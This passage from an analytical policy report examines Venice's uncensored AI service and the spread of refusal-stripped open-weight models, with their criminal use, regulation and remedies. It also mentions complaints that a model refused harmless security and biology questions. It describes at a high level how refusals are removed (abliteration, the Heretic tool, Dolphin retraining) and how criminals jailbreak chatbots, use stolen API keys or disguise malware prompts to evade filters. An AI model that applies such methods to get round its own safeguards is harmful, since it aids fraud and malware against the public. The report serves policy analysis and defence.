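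Venice and Dolphin then tried to remove the remaining refusals. TAO Daily's *OpenAI’s Worst Nightmare Just Shipped using Bittensor*, an enthusiastic article on a cryptocurrency site, reports that Venice Uncensored 1.2 refused none of more than 4,000 prompts that models commonly refuse. It says Dolphin both trained the model and wrote a test of refusals, the Dolphin Refusals Benchmark. If the prompts came from that benchmark, Dolphin was assessing its own model with its own test. Answering a request for spyware is also easier than writing spyware that works, and none of these figures measures the quality of the answers.

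OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), the listing through which outside developers can use the model, provides a little evidence of what people do with it. The listing ranks the public apps that send the model the most text, and SillyTavern, a program popular for role-play with invented characters, is second. This fits the lawful uses that Venice's supporters describe, but a criminal has no reason to send requests through an app that appears in a public ranking.

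### Growth and the 2026 funding

On 1 July 2026 Venice announced its first outside investment, a $65 million round led by the investment firm Dragonfly at a valuation of $1 billion. According to The Block, the investors received 8.98% of the company plus some of its VVV cryptocurrency and rights to buy more. At a $1 billion valuation, $65 million would buy only 6.5%, so the announced figure seems a little high.

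Venice reported about 850,000 registered users in early 2025, and it claimed 3 million in April 2026 and more than 3.5 million by July. Neither funding report updates the early 2025 figure of 50,000 daily users. Revenue was running at more than $70 million a year, and the company said it had become profitable in the first quarter. It had about 45 employees.

By July 2026, Venice offered more than 200 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it accesses through those companies' systems. Venice cannot remove the refusals from the closed models because it doesn't have their weights. It now offers some of the most cautious models on the market, as well as one that Dolphin trained never to refuse.

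The Block quotes Voorhees as saying Venice is building a platform for "at least a few hundred million people and several billion AI agents" (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). The company plans to spend the money on its first data centre, hiring, acquisitions and expanding into new markets. Neither The Block nor SiliconANGLE lists preventing misuse among the plans. The data centre could affect privacy. Once Venice owns the GPUs it now rents, it will have both the readable prompts and the account records, and users of Private mode will depend even more on its promise not to look at their prompts.

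## Evidence and argument about uncensored open-weight models, 2025 to 2026

Security companies have documented a good deal of criminal AI use since mid-2025. Most of the recorded cases involve mainstream models such as Gemini and Claude, which criminals use deceptive prompts on or access through stolen accounts. Uncensored models appear much less often, but their use is much harder to observe.

### What criminals are documented to use

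Cisco Talos described criminals as increasingly drawn to uncensored models, but also explained why many jailbreak legitimate chatbots instead. The better uncensored models need expensive hardware, and many sellers of criminal chatbots are frauds.

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that jailbreaks dominated the criminal AI market at the end of 2025. Sellers mostly charged for access to commercial models whose restrictions they had bypassed. The seller of Xanthorox, for example, asked $300 a month for what he called an uncensored model on his own servers, but the evidence suggested that it used Google's models or similar ones. Anyone could download an uncensored model from Hugging Face, but the researchers judged that none was as powerful as the Gemini model that Xanthorox seemed to use.

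In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which could check Google's own records, confirmed in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and said that Google had disabled the accounts. It also described a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service at the owner's expense. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), published in June, describes a more mixed market that includes criminals' own installations of open-weight models. But Rapid7 says that criminals with little money often default to free tools and stolen access to legitimate services, and it gives no market shares.

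Individual cases support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes cases of criminals selling AI-written ransomware and using AI coding agents for data extortion. In June 2026 Google sued a Chinese group over phishing software that allegedly used Gemini and other AI tools to build scam websites. According to Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*, Google alleged that the sites were used to defraud more than 100,000 people.

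At least one documented attack used a model on Hugging Face. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware, sent to state agencies, that used the model to write code for finding and stealing files. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, the team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia. This was suspected espionage rather than ordinary crime, and Ciancaglini and Sancho do not say whether the model was uncensored.

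The security companies profit from alarm about these threats, and Google's February report includes an invitation to book a product demonstration. But Google had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how much criminals liked Gemini. A more serious problem is that nobody can search the records of a model on a criminal's laptop, as companies can with their own chatbots. Venice does not store conversations either. The evidence therefore probably understates the use of uncensored models, by an unknown amount.

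Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. About 20 advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught people how to run such models themselves instead of paying for something like WormGPT. The listings are evidence of interest and some skill, but they do not show how many readers followed the instructions or committed a crime afterwards.

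Apart from The Register's 2026 report of a fraudster using Venice, no known court case or threat report ties the service to a real attack. Trend Micro, Google and Rapid7 do not list Venice among the criminal tools they describe. The closest evidence is from 10a Labs, which found 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use either Venice's developer access or Venice Uncensored. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, at least one is a WormGPT clone. Its developer evidently thought Venice suitable for a criminal chatbot, but the published code does not show that anyone used it on a victim.

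### The growing supply

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models (altered so that they no longer refuse requests) in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The total probably includes many copies. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on cheaper hardware.

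The number of new original uncensored models was also increasing quickly. In late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automated the process of uncensoring a model, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work internally. Before the release, people were publishing about 89 new uncensored models a month. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338 a month. Venice sells access to one model made with Heretic. Hugging Face also hosts 73 repackaged copies of Venice's own model, Venice Uncensored.

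These numbers measure supply, and much of that supply has little to do with hacking. Of the 11,598 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified, 3,446 had descriptions mentioning sexual role-play and 413 had descriptions mentioning offensive cybersecurity. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, but it used a language model to sort them and did not measure the model's error rate.

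Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, has since made the technique into a business. On 31 August 2026 it released an uncensored model that it advertised for offensive hacking and security testing that "other models refuse to do". Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that Abliteration built it from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that same month.

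A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that even its models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. A company can evidently sell an uncensored model and still name specific limits, which makes Venice's vagueness about its own safeguards harder to excuse.

### The argument over access

Weidmann defends uncensored models. He told NPR that AI is a tool for processing and finding information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because people can use tools for many purposes. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they "will lock in power structure forever".

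The search-engine comparison has the same weakness as when Voorhees made it, because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, also writes the program. The argument about power is stronger. According to Wright, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. A small company that cannot get help testing its own defences is worse off than a large one with a security department. But this mainly supports letting people download and alter models, and does not require a company to answer every stranger's request for ransomware.

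Some people who worry about these models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says they can help catch criminals and study cyberattacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research group supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, says police could use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. Neither use obviously requires an anonymous public service, since a provider could check that a customer was a police force or a security firm. But such checks would exclude the hobbyists and students Weidmann has in mind.

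Hunter worries mainly about encouragement. He told Michigan Public that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. This danger differs from the one Certo described because the conversation may harm the person even if the technical advice is useless.

In late April 2026 NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available the software was, and that people could use it to "destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction". He described it as being on "kind of the black market", but Hugging Face is a public website, which if anything supports his point about access. His point about weapons is much less well supported, because a demonstration can show that a model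 will answer, as Certo's tests did, without showing that the answer would work.

Evidence of actual harm remains anecdotal. Two examples show intent but not a completed attack. The Counter Extremism Project found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum recommending Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls.

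The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, is more cautious. It recommends that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and says that hosting sites can restrict models trained for harmful purposes. But it accepts that abilities useful in medicine or research can also cause harm. In a passage that Michigan Public quotes, it adds that "once weights are public, distinguishing legitimate from malicious uses can be difficult".

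### Does a hosted service add risk when the weights are public?

Venice arguably adds little, because anyone can download Venice Uncensored and run it without Venice. The model has 24 billion parameters. In a heavily compressed copy, each parameter takes up about half a byte, so the weights need roughly 12 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer can provide. Free programs such as Ollama can install many uncensored models with a single command. A criminal who runs a model this way needs no subscription or account and doesn't depend on a company that might later change its policies.

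By the same arithmetic, the larger models that Venice offered in May 2025 need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has: nearly 120 gigabytes for Qwen3 235B and about 335 for the full version of DeepSeek R1. Venice rented the machines, wrote permissive instructions and charged $18 a month. A criminal could rent a suitable server, but would have to set it up and pay much more. So Venice gave criminals the least extra help with the model whose refusals it had paid to remove, and probably the most with large models whose makers had trained them to refuse some requests.

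Convenience also seems to affect how many people use these models. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic increased the supply of models, and coincided with Ollama becoming easier to use. This is only a correlation, and most of those applications are not clearly criminal, but it is some evidence that publishing a model's weights does not make it equally available to everyone. A website that works immediately gives an advantage to a would-be fraudster who has never installed a model.

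A hosted service, however, gives someone the power to intervene. Google could disable the accounts behind Xanthorox. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect malware that sends requests to a commercial model to be short-lived, because the provider can cancel its API key. Researchers at New York University showed a way around this with experimental ransomware that used a downloaded model instead. It had to download 11 gigabytes onto each infected computer, which a victim might well notice.

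That power reduces risk only if the company uses it. In May 2025, Venice offered the convenience of a hosted service with no known filter for malware requests. Venice also could not review past conversations, which weakens the common objection that strict rules drive criminals to local models, where nobody can watch them.

Venice probably added some risk in 2025, mostly by helping people who lacked the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves. The added risk was probably small for phishing, since Reuters found that mainstream chatbots would write phishing emails after mild persuasion. It may have been larger for malware, but nobody has measured it.

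### What better models would change

The programs Certo obtained were short and of familiar types. A year later, in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a more serious case. It was the first time Google had found criminals with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed the second login check on a popular tool for administering computers, although an attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score.

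The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped them in time. Google did not think they had used Gemini and did not identify the model, so the case is not evidence that uncensored models could do such work. However, it shows that Certo's examples are a poor guide to what criminals can now get from AI in general.

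Open-weight models will probably catch up with that standard soon. The International AI Safety Report puts them less than a year behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, by mid-2027 people could download models as capable as the best of mid-2026, and Abliteration has shown how quickly an uncensored version can follow. Getting the strongest models first gives defenders some advantage, because they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This helps only where someone looks for the flaws and users install the fixes.

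Hosting would then matter more than it did in 2025. The most capable open-weight models tend to be large, and an agent that spends hours searching software for flaws needs far more computing power than a chatbot writing one email. Few criminals could supply that at home. But small models are improving too, and eventually a laptop may do what now needs a rack of servers. Rules for hosted services would therefore only delay criminals' access to any given ability, perhaps by a year or two. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use the time.

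### Remedies and the law

Developers could filter the training data before they release a model's weights. Early research suggests that removing material about biological weapons makes a model less likely to give harmful answers on the subject, according to Michigan Public. Such filtering would have done little to prevent Venice's phishing email or keylogger, because a fake bank alert closely resembles a real one, and a model that can write ordinary Windows software has most of the ability needed to write a keylogger.

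Developers could also try to make refusals resistant to tampering. If Mistral had managed this, Venice Uncensored would have been harder for Dolphin to make. But Venice could have used another developer's model, and it would still have controlled the system prompt. The method works only if nearly every developer of a capable open-weight model adopts it, and it cannot change the copies people already have.

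American law did not require either measure in September 2026. The month before, the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework for the largest developers to submit new models for a government safety check. The framework exempted open-source models, and Wright reports that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. Lin and colleagues list the EU's AI Act and laws in Colorado and California among existing AI regulations, but call for governments to oversee high-risk models, especially uncensored ones.

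Hugging Face could remove more uncensored models if it looked for them itself, as Lin and colleagues recommend, since its moderators currently rely on users' reports. But Lin and colleagues also found a third of the uncensored models they had identified on at least one of five other sites, so removing models from one site leaves many copies elsewhere. 10a Labs suggests the more practical approach of targeting a few prolific redistributors. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, so this would affect much more of the supply than targeting individual developers. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available if sites start removing abliterated models.

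None of this would have affected Venice much, because it commissioned its uncensored model directly from Dolphin and could have kept the file on its own servers. Removing the 73 repackaged copies might have made the model slightly harder for other people to get and sent some of them back to Venice.

A legal duty on hosted services to block obvious requests for malware would have made the biggest difference. If Venice had been under that duty, a filter could probably have stopped Certo's requests for a keylogger, ransomware and spyware. Disguised requests are harder to block. Google found malware called HONESTCUE that sent Gemini prompts requesting only a program to download and run a file, and Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that such a prompt is not malicious in itself. A filter strict enough to block it would also block requests from many ordinary programmers.

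Several American proposals would put more responsibility on AI companies, although they were written with other cases in mind:

- Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots take part in crime, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reported in September 2026. This could apply to Venice if the final law covered text that a user later turned into an attack.
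- The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would make leading AI companies build a means of shutting down their systems, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", a threshold reported by Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A service that writes rough keyloggers would almost certainly fall below it.
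- Lawmakers and lawyers are also debating whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or rules from the Federal Trade Commission could make companies liable for break-ins by their AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer in existing law.

Courts have not settled how far a chatbot company is responsible for what its users do. OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Venice would find the first argument harder to make, because ransomware written on request is more than factual information. The second argument could protect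 Venice if the court accepts it.

Monitoring would raise the hardest question for a company that sells privacy, because it can sometimes prevent harm, but some of Venice's customers presumably pay to avoid it. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. A filter that blocks a request without reporting the user is a milder measure.

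Finally, the authorities can prosecute the user. Fraud is illegal whatever software the fraudster uses, and Congress has passed the Take It Down Act to address one AI-related harm, fake intimate images published without consent. FindLaw reports that federal prosecutors used the act to charge a 20-year-old Texan in May 2026. The Department of Justice announced a second arrest, in New Jersey, at the same time.

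Prosecutors in such cases benefit from records that Venice promises not to keep. The FBI used a search warrant to get the prompts that a man had allegedly given Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. If Venice has kept its promise, a similar warrant served on it would produce no prompts, and investigators would have to find them on the suspect's device or proceed without them. Prosecution would not have affected what Certo reported in May 2025, because Certo had not identified an offender.
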